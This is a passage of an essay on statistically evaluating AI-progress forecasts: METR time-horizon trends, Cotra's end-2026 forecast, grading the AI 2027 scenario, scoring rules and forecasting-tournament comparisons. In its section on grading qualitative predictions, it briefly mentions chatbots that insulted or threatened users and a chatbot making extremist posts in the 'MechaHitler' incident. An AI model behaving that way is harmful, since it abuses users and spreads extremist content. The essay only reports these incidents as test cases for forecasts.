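One way to test these rates is to extrapolate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days later on 5 February 2026. The predicted horizon is 60 × 2^(346/d) minutes, where d is the doubling time in days. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes). The first row uses 207 days for the original seven-month doubling time.

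| Doubling time | Estimated | Data | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 191 minutes |
| 131 days | January 2026 | 2023 to November 2025 | 374 minutes |
| 89 days | January 2026 | 2024 to November 2025 | 890 minutes |

The first prediction is too low by a factor of 3.8 and the second by a factor of 1.9, while the third is 24% too high. Using 196 days instead of 207 raises the first prediction only to 203 minutes. The actual increase corresponds to a doubling time of 97 days.

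METR estimated the two faster rates from data that included models released up to November 2025, which covers about nine of the eleven months being predicted. Only the 207-day rate was fixed before most of the outcomes were known, so the comparison does not show that the 89-day rate was the best forecast.

A test of all three rates on new data would have to start from Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. The rates predict horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.6 hours for Opus 4.6, based on Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. All three predictions fall within METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

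The end date also matters. The doubling time is 134 days if the calculation ends on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 still had the longest horizon METR had measured, and 97 days if it ends three weeks later, when Opus 4.6 was released. Ending on the day of a new record gives the fastest rate of progress, so analysts should fix the end date in advance.

Starting from a single model adds another source of error. The 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, and every prediction scales with this starting value. Across that interval, predictions at the 207-day rate range from 102 to 338 minutes. A line fitted to many models would average out some of this error.

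If the confidence intervals are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.44 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.93 doublings for Opus 4.6. If the two errors are also independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.44² + 0.93²), or 1.03 doublings.

| Doubling time | Observed minus predicted | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.91 doublings | 6% |
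| 131 days | 0.94 doublings | 36% |
| 89 days | −0.30 doublings | 77% |

On this calculation, even the seven-month (207-day) rate narrowly passes. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. The test of this rate depends on whether the true horizon could be much shorter than 12 hours, so the analyst might reasonably use the narrower lower side. The p-value then drops to about 1%, and the test rejects the rate.

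Real variation in progress raises the p-value again, to about 3% if it adds a standard deviation of half a doubling. The two measurement errors also aren't fully independent, because METR tested both models on many of the same tasks, and a task set that overstates one model's ability may overstate the other's. The test gives some evidence that progress was faster than the original rate, but it can't distinguish between doubling times of 131 and 89 days.

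METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle rate implies a horizon of 266 to 564 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is below the measured 719 minutes. METR obtained the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it shows how much the rate might change with different tasks, but not how far the next model might deviate from the trend.

The two horizons also aren't strictly comparable. The 60 minutes comes from the table METR published in January 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis on 3 March, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes that correction. The change for Opus 4.5 gives an idea of the size of the mismatch. Its horizon was 320 minutes in January, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours (294 minutes) from the data file as it stood in October.

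Some errors in measuring time horizons don't affect estimates of how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If human times are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the ratios between horizons and the doubling time stay the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have introduced such a bias by using stronger engineers on harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data.

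Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's new estimates for the two GPT-4 versions it re-tested are about 3.5 minutes, so trends that start in 2023 include this easy stretch. This may explain some of their speed. If so, the same rate of improvement in AI would produce slower doublings later.

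Extrapolating the trend in METR's horizons forecasts only later METR horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the gap between the extrapolation and OpenAI's figures widened between June and October 2026. The comparison is evidence against using the trend to predict everyday research work, which is messier than METR's automatically scored tasks, but it doesn't test whether the trend predicts results on METR's own tasks.

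### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by stating a distribution for a particular date. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recounts on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she did so on 14 January 2026. She forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

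Opus 4.6 appeared three weeks later. In February, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

Her three percentiles imply a 20% chance of more than 40 hours but don't specify how that probability is distributed, so a test at the 5% level needs an assumption about the tails. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon is normal, fits her numbers well with a median of 24 hours and a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Its central 95% range is about 8 to 75 hours. It gives a 0.7% chance of more than 100 hours, so the test would reject the January forecast if the outcome were that high.

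That calculation assumes METR can measure the horizon exactly. If Cotra's distribution describes the true horizon, the analyst has to add measurement error before comparing it with a published estimate. Suppose the error at the end of the year has a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, the same as for Opus 4.6. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.84² + 0.93²), or 1.25 doublings.

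| | True horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20th to 80th percentile | 15–40 hours | 12–50 hours |
| Central 95% range | 8–75 hours | 4–131 hours |
| Chance of more than 100 hours | 0.7% | 5% |

With measurement error added to Cotra's distribution, a measured horizon of 100 hours would now pass a two-sided test. But if she was predicting the number METR would publish, her distribution should already include that error, and adding it again would make the test too lenient. Forecasters have to say whether they are predicting the published measurement or the true horizon.

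The intervals are wide because METR has few very long tasks. When it increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even then, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and had to estimate the rest. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, which leaves few tasks hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

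Measurement error also biases the longest measured horizon upwards. If three models have the same true horizon and independent errors of 0.93 doublings, the highest of the three estimates will typically be about 1.7 times the true value. Because METR tests models on the same tasks, their errors are partly shared and the bias should be smaller. Still, the longest published horizon is more likely to be an overestimate than one chosen at random.

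A second complication is that a model can do too well for METR to measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a result of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Statisticians call this kind of result a censored observation, because only a lower limit is known.

The analyst treats a result known only to exceed 16 hours like a milestone that hasn't arrived by the test date, using the forecast probability of everything above that limit, 1 − F(16). If that were the result at the end of the year, Cotra's distribution would have given it a 76% chance, and its transformed value u could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1. The result would be consistent with her forecast, but the actual record could be 17 hours or 170.

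Recording the result as exactly 16 hours would give u = 0.24 and make progress look slower than she expected, when it may have been much faster. Leaving it out would also bias the test downwards, because the strongest models are the only ones METR's tasks can't measure.

A lower limit can still count against a forecast that was too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling time of 207 days gives a forecast of 4.3 hours by 8 May 2026, and a doubling time of 131 days gives 10 hours. Both are below the lower limit of 16 hours, the first by a factor of 3.7. A doubling time of 89 days gives 30 hours, and the lower limit can't show whether that was too high.

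Cotra's forecast can't be resolved until the end of December 2026, and may be difficult to resolve even then. By 6 October, METR had logged no update to its chart since May. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. The update found that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

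With longer tasks, METR could estimate the horizon instead of giving only a lower limit. But when Cotra made her forecast, METR's tasks were mostly well-defined software problems, and the same model could have a shorter horizon on a set that includes open-ended work. She had warned in February that her colleagues might struggle to create enough new software tasks of a similar kind. If an analyst resolves the forecast with the old tasks, any record above 16 hours will pass. If the analyst uses the new tasks, the forecast could fail because the tasks changed, unless METR reports a separate horizon for software tasks like those in the original set.

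## Grading a scenario that states no probabilities

The scenario *AI 2027* gives no percentiles, whereas Cotra gave three. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over the company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, by the end of the year. The scenario gives a single value for each date for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other quantities.

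### Why a consistency test needs a distribution

An analyst can't calculate a p-value from a single predicted value. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. Suppose the authors' uncertainty followed a normal distribution centred on 85%. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the p-value is 3.6% and the test rejects the forecast. With 10 points, it is 29% and the forecast passes. Nothing in the scenario implies either standard deviation, so the result depends on which one the analyst chooses.

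An analyst also can't reject the scenario just because some of its details were wrong. If a story has twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 1.2% chance that all twenty are right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are useful even if each one is unlikely. When they launched the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality".

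The group had a model that produced many possible trajectories for time horizons. An analyst could check where the real horizons fall among them, much as seismologists do with simulated earthquake histories. That would test the model but leave most of the scenario's other figures untested.

### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario as a multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress is on pace with the scenario, 2 means it is twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast.

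A simple formula that fits this definition divides the actual change by the predicted change:

m = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

For SWE-bench Verified, the starting value was 72%, so m = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5/13, or 0.19. One more percentage point on the actual score would have raised the multiplier to 0.27. Logarithms make more sense for quantities that grow exponentially, such as revenue.

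An analyst can also divide the time a value took to be reached in the scenario by the time it actually took. In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which gives a multiplier of about 0.4. Lifland puts the multiplier at 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

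The two formulas agree if both paths are straight lines, but real progress is uneven, so the result depends on the date of the check. By the end of 2025, the best SWE-bench Verified score was 81%. If mid-2025 means the start of August and the scenario's path was straight, the scenario reached 81% in about 2.8 months. Actual progress to that score took at most nine months, so the multiplier is at least 0.31, compared with 0.19 when checked at mid-year.

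Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025.

### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading on 12 February 2026, using outcomes up to the end of 2025. They concluded that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on pace.

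| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 by the formula above |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Computing power | Seven predictions | Mostly as predicted | About 1 for most |
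| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising during 2025 | About the level assumed for the start | 0.17 |

The overall figure of 58% to 66% comes from grouping 15 predictions into categories and then combining the categories. The range reflects different types of average and isn't a confidence interval. The result depends on this weighting, since averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

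The direct averages are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Suppose those seven averaged 1. The other eight must then have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. If computing power is instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four average 0.53, the overall mean is 0.63. The number of categories is an assumption, but in this example weighting alone can account for most of the gap.

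The authors prefer categories because they don't consider computing power central to tracking AI progress. Most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. Their argument is reasonable, and they published both sets of figures. But they could have fixed the weights in April 2025, when nobody knew which choice would make the scenario look better.

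*Second Thoughts* argued that the speed-up of AI research was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario's later events depend on AI accelerating its own development. If so, a multiplier of 0.17 on that item would matter far more than the average.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 0.17 mostly reflects a change in their estimate of the starting point. After they wrote the scenario, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The two then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, but still graded progress against the old estimate.

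Suppose, using invented figures, that the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.20 to 1.50, and the latest estimate is 1.25. Measured from 1.20, the gain is 0.05 out of 0.30, a pace of 0.17. If the true starting point was 1.05, the gain is 0.20 out of 0.30, a pace of 0.67. The lower figure correctly shows that the speed-up is behind schedule, but it greatly understates how fast the speed-up is rising. Lifland also notes that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the grade compares one estimate with another.

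### Two curves for the same time horizon

The time-horizon item has two multipliers because the forecast had two versions. Real 80% time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. The graph the group first published showed a different curve, which contained an error, and real time horizons were advancing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

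Both figures use the same outcomes, adjusted for METR's new task set. The 0.66 is the grade for the forecast that readers saw, and the 1.04 is the grade for what the model implied after the authors corrected the graph. A prospective test has to use the published curve. The corrected curve is still useful for judging the model if the analyst reports it separately. In an average of five equally weighted categories, switching between the two would move the total by nearly eight percentage points, about the width of the whole range from 58% to 66%.

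Even the corrected comparison depends on which trajectory is used. The model produced many, and the authors used a central one among those that reached a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. An archive of the forecast therefore needs to include the code, the parameters and the rule for selecting a trajectory, as well as the plotted values.

The same problem will return at the end of 2026. The April 2025 model's trajectory reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. In the group's newer model, a trajectory built by hand to match the scenario's speed reaches about a working year, roughly seventeen times as long. A result between the two could be far ahead of one version of the scenario and far behind the other.

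### Revisions during 2026

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure.

The increase alone doesn't show that progress sped up, because the authors also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025, and they split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Dropping a category with a pace of 0.19 from five that average 0.65 would raise the average to 0.77 even if progress hadn't changed. Removing predictions that were on pace would lower the average. To separate the two causes, the authors would have to grade the old list with new data, or the new list with data from the end of 2025.

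Some of the outcomes had changed, however. In their comments on *Second Thoughts*, Kokotajlo said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and Lifland said that valuation was now close to the $1 trillion predicted for April 2026. One reader disagreed about valuation, because the official figure for OpenAI was $852 billion. Lifland was relying on the higher price in private markets, and the scenario hadn't specified which figure to use.

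The AI Futures Project published its next update on 10 November 2026 under the heading "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The heading returns to the scenario's original year for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

### Authors as judges

Kokotajlo and Lifland decided which qualitative predictions had come true, and they were often frank about failures. In February they reported that the leading American companies were within two months of each other, whereas the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. They also dismissed one success as an easy prediction because it was already true at publication. In August they described the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, since the scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects and it hadn't.

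The scenario's wording also made some predictions hard to grade. It said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when chatbots had insulted or threatened users. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had prompted. In the "MechaHitler" incident of 2025, a chatbot made extremist posts, and the authors couldn't decide whether this counted because it was partly prompted and partly spontaneous.

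They also graded AI's ability to help make biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the companies had done so as a precaution, and that a precaution was much weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability.

A loose standard can produce the same verdict from quite different facts. The August update judged the scenario's claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind to be "basically right", citing a gap of about seven months. A copy of the same update on another site, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives the gap as about four months and reaches the same verdict. An analyst who wants to check the grading later would need to archive that copy too.

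The forecasters had chosen a survey to measure public concern about AI, and when it showed no increase, they called this their biggest predictive error. They also wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right about the survey, but forecasters are much more likely to question a measure after a miss than after a hit.

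An independent grader doesn't share the authors' interest in the result but still has to choose a scoring rule. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) followed 53 predictions and, a year after publication, rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. It rated four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Excluding the nine raises the success rate to 61%, and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87%. The tracker describes its 51% as broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the 65% measures the speed of progress relative to the scenario, not the share of predictions that were on track. A scenario running at 65% of its predicted pace could have almost any share of its predictions on track, depending on how much delay the grader allows.

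Partial credit also affects the score. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, lists the conditions that would change each grade, which makes it harder to adjust later grades to fit an overall impression.

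### From a past pace to an arrival date

The authors also used the multiplier to revise the scenario's dates. They described this as a forecasting method in which one writes a detailed trajectory, waits, estimates how fast reality is following it, and speeds up or slows down the forecast to match. If the scenario places an event T months after its start, and reality moves at a constant m times the scenario's pace, the revised forecast places the event T/m months after the start.

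In the scenario, takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, which matches the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The table shows the same calculation for the other averages from February.

| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
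|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 0.58 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Authors' overall figure | 0.65 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 0.75 | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 0.84 | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the start by about a year. Averaging paces also gives a different answer from averaging delays. If one quantity is on pace and another is moving at half speed, their average pace is 0.75, which stretches the schedule by a factor of 1.33. Averaging their separate stretch factors, 1 and 2, gives 1.5.

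A larger assumption is that the ratio will persist. After nine months at a pace of 0.65, reality is about three months behind the scenario. If that delay stayed fixed, takeoff would begin around April 2027, eight months earlier than a constant ratio implies. The delay could also grow faster than a constant ratio implies, because the scenario relies on AI speeding up research and a late start would postpone that help. Nine months of data is too little to tell which will happen. The ratio for a single quantity can change quickly, as when valuation went from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on trend within months.

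Besides using a constant ratio, the authors used their newer model to allow for the slowdown they expected in the growth of computing power and research staff. This moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They noted that the model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware research, which would shorten the takeoff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the multiplier limited weight in their personal forecasts. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the adjusted figure. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

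In August, a pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% implied early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. He found it encouraging that these dates roughly matched those from three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding. But the grading of *AI 2027* also uses time horizons and revenue, along with a closely related measure of research speed-up. If one of these series is misleading, it could push both the grading and the extrapolations in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they used separate data.

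## Comparing rival forecasts as outcomes arrive

An analyst can compare two forecasts on the same outcomes to find out which forecaster, given the same information, did better. A p-value or a pace multiplier can't show this on its own, because each is calculated for one forecast at a time. The comparison also often requires fewer outcomes than rejecting a bad forecast.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty independent milestones a 50% chance, another gives each 70%, and 70% is right. As the first section showed, a consistency test rejects the 50% forecast only 42% of the time. But the outcomes are more probable under the 70% forecast whenever thirteen or more milestones arrive, which happens 77% of the time. If 50% is right, however, comparing the forecasts this way favors the wrong one more often than the consistency test rejects the right one, because thirteen or more milestones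 still arrive 13% of the time.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

To compare forecasters fairly, an analyst needs a proper scoring rule, which, unlike γ, rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they actually believe. Two such rules are commonly used for yes-or-no questions. Let p be the forecast probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

- The Brier score is (p − x)².
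- The logarithmic score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Lower is better for both. Added up over independent questions, the logarithmic score is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected score is lowest there. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected score with respect to p is (p − q)/[p(1 − p)], so the minimum is again at p = q.

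Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. The absolute error |p − x| rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an error of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming 100%.

Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen. Forecaster A gave nine of them 90% and the tenth 0.1%, while forecaster B gave all ten 65%. A has the better average Brier score (0.109 to 0.123, where lower is better), but B has the better average logarithmic score (0.43 to 0.79, where lower is also better). The Brier score for a single question can't exceed 1, which limits how much one terrible forecast can worsen A's average, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

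Scoring rules can also rank real forecasts differently. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, compared five models that forecast the number of Italian earthquakes in the coming week. One model was best by squared error, and a weighted average of three models was best by a score that corresponds to the Poisson log-likelihood. The researchers explain the difference by considering an official who should pay for a precaution if the expected number of earthquakes exceeds a threshold that depends on its cost and benefit. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, whereas the Poisson score gives more weight to low ones. Because officials have to act on very small probabilities of damaging earthquakes, Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant. The same argument supports using the logarithmic score for AI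 forecasts if people will use them to prepare for unlikely events.

### Likelihood ratios and paired tests

The likelihood ratio of forecast A to forecast B is the probability of the observed outcomes under A divided by their probability under B. Its logarithm is the difference between the forecasts' total logarithmic scores. If an analyst thought beforehand that one of the two forecasts was right, and that each was equally likely to be, the ratio equals the odds in favour of A after the outcomes are known.

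RELM's testers planned to compare two models, A and B, with a likelihood ratio test. As Bray and Schoenberg describe it, the analyst subtracts B's log-likelihood from A's, simulates outcomes from A, and rejects A if the observed difference is unusually low compared with the simulated differences. The analyst then repeats the test with B as the null hypothesis.

Testing each forecast separately can reject both or neither. With the 50% and 70% forecasts for twenty milestones, the test rejects the 70% forecast if ten or fewer arrive, the 50% forecast if fifteen or more arrive, and neither if eleven to fourteen arrive. With a hundred milestones, it rejects both if 59, 60 or 61 arrive, although one forecast still has a higher likelihood than the other.

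In 2011, Rhoades and colleagues introduced two paired tests that don't assume either model is true. Both use the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods on each observation. The T-test assumes these differences are independent and normally distributed, and checks whether their average is further from zero than chance would explain. The W-test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, assumes only that the differences are independent and symmetrically distributed.

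Brehmer and colleagues found that the T-test ranks models correctly but miscalculates the variance, so its p-values are unreliable. They recommend replacing it with the Diebold–Mariano test from economics. For each day t, the analyst adds up each model's score over all map cells and takes the difference, dₜ. With T days and an average difference d̄, the test statistic is

z = √T × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2[γ̂(1) + … + γ̂(L)]

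Here γ̂(0) is the variance of the daily differences, and γ̂(l) is their covariance with the differences l days earlier. Each Italian forecast covered seven days and each model produced a new one daily, so forecasts issued up to six days apart overlapped. The researchers therefore set L to 6. If the two models are equally good, z follows a standard normal distribution once T is large enough.

The test was checked on two artificial models. Each day, one model received one of two real forecasts at random and the other received the remaining one, so neither had an advantage. Over 400 repetitions, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when the models are equally good.

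In the real comparison, over 5,514 forecast days, the weighted average beat the best single model only narrowly, with a one-sided p-value of 12%. That single model led one of its rivals by a total of 464 units of log-likelihood. Because the forecasts overlap, this total counts each earthquake about seven times, so the real lead was about 66, which still implies a likelihood ratio of more than 10²⁸ to one. Yet the Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 6%. The results differ because the likelihood ratio assumes that one of the two models, including its Poisson counts, describes earthquakes correctly, whereas the Diebold–Mariano test allows both to be wrong and uses the daily variation to estimate how easily the lead could have gone the other way. Even a huge ratio can be quite fragile when most of the lead comes from a few active periods.

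A paired test can also show that a lead could easily be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, on questions about world events. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that the p-value was 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a statistically significant lead of 20.03 points.

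These tests need many outcomes. Brehmer and colleagues say the normal approximation typically works once the number of outcomes, T, is in the low thousands. The Diebold–Mariano test also assumes that score differences behave the same way throughout the period, which is doubtful when the pace of AI progress changes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest published comparison of rival groups that includes AI forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, and others were experts in the relevant fields. The organisers mainly wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions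 was related to beliefs about long-term risk.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

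| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, multiplied | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 65 |

If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Both groups still did worse on these questions than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The superforecasters averaged 0.82 and the experts 0.58.

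The ratio of 65 overstates the evidence, partly because the percentage for each benchmark is probably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. That chance is always larger for the group that forecast higher scores, whatever the real score is. Suppose one group forecasts a score of 50 and another forecasts 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the real score is 50. The first group is exactly right, but it gives a score of 50 or more a 50% chance, while the second group gives it 84%. A proper likelihood ratio compares the probability densities at the real score. If both groups' forecasts for each benchmark were normal distributions of equal width, the three benchmarks would give a ratio of 5.7 instead of 17, and adding the olympiad would bring it to 21 instead of 65.

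The questions also weren't independent, because the same advances in language models could raise every score. A superforecaster who learned that AI had done far better than expected on MATH would surely have raised their probability of a high MMLU score, so the MMLU result would then have surprised them less.

How much this matters depends on how each group thought the questions were connected, which we can't tell from the separate probabilities. If a single pace of progress determined all four outcomes, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one. That was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a ratio of only 3.7.

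In an intermediate case, the four outcomes are possible only if progress is fast, and are independent of each other if it is. If superforecasters gave fast progress a 25% chance and experts gave it 50%, the chance of all four outcomes was about 0.2% for the superforecasters and 1.6% for the experts, a ratio of 8. If both groups gave fast progress the same chance, the ratio would still be 65, because they would disagree separately about each question. The four surprises could therefore count as anything from one piece of evidence to four.

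The paired tests have the same difficulty. The experts did better on all four questions, but with only four, a one-sided W-test can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 6.25%. A T-test on the logarithms of the four ratios gives about 0.25%, because the ratios are so similar. But a single disagreement about the pace of AI could well have made them similar, and in that case the T-test overstates the evidence by treating the four results as independent.

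The Institute singled out the same four questions as showing unexpectedly fast progress. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups were nearly equal partly because experts in other fields were also optimistic about technology, but wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Many other questions concerned unlikely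 events that didn't happen. If one group gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their scores barely differ when it doesn't happen. The experts' large lead on four questions comes to a difference in Brier score of only 0.025 per question when averaged over all 38.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which group to trust about AI, and the AI questions alone are too few and too closely related to settle it. Participants' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

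### Simple forecasts that are hard to beat

Beating a rival means little if both forecasts are less accurate than a rule anyone could apply. The tournament's organisers used two such rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, both superforecasters and experts, failed to beat either.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

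The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to the choice of questions. Many were about rare events, which a no-change forecast gets right almost every time, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence about AI benchmarks, where scores have risen quickly. A no-change forecast would have done very badly on the four AI questions, so beating it would prove almost nothing. For quantities that change quickly, the trend is a better reference.

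To calculate a logarithmic score for the trend, the analyst also has to set its spread in advance. The spread can be estimated from past errors, for example, as with the technology costs discussed earlier.

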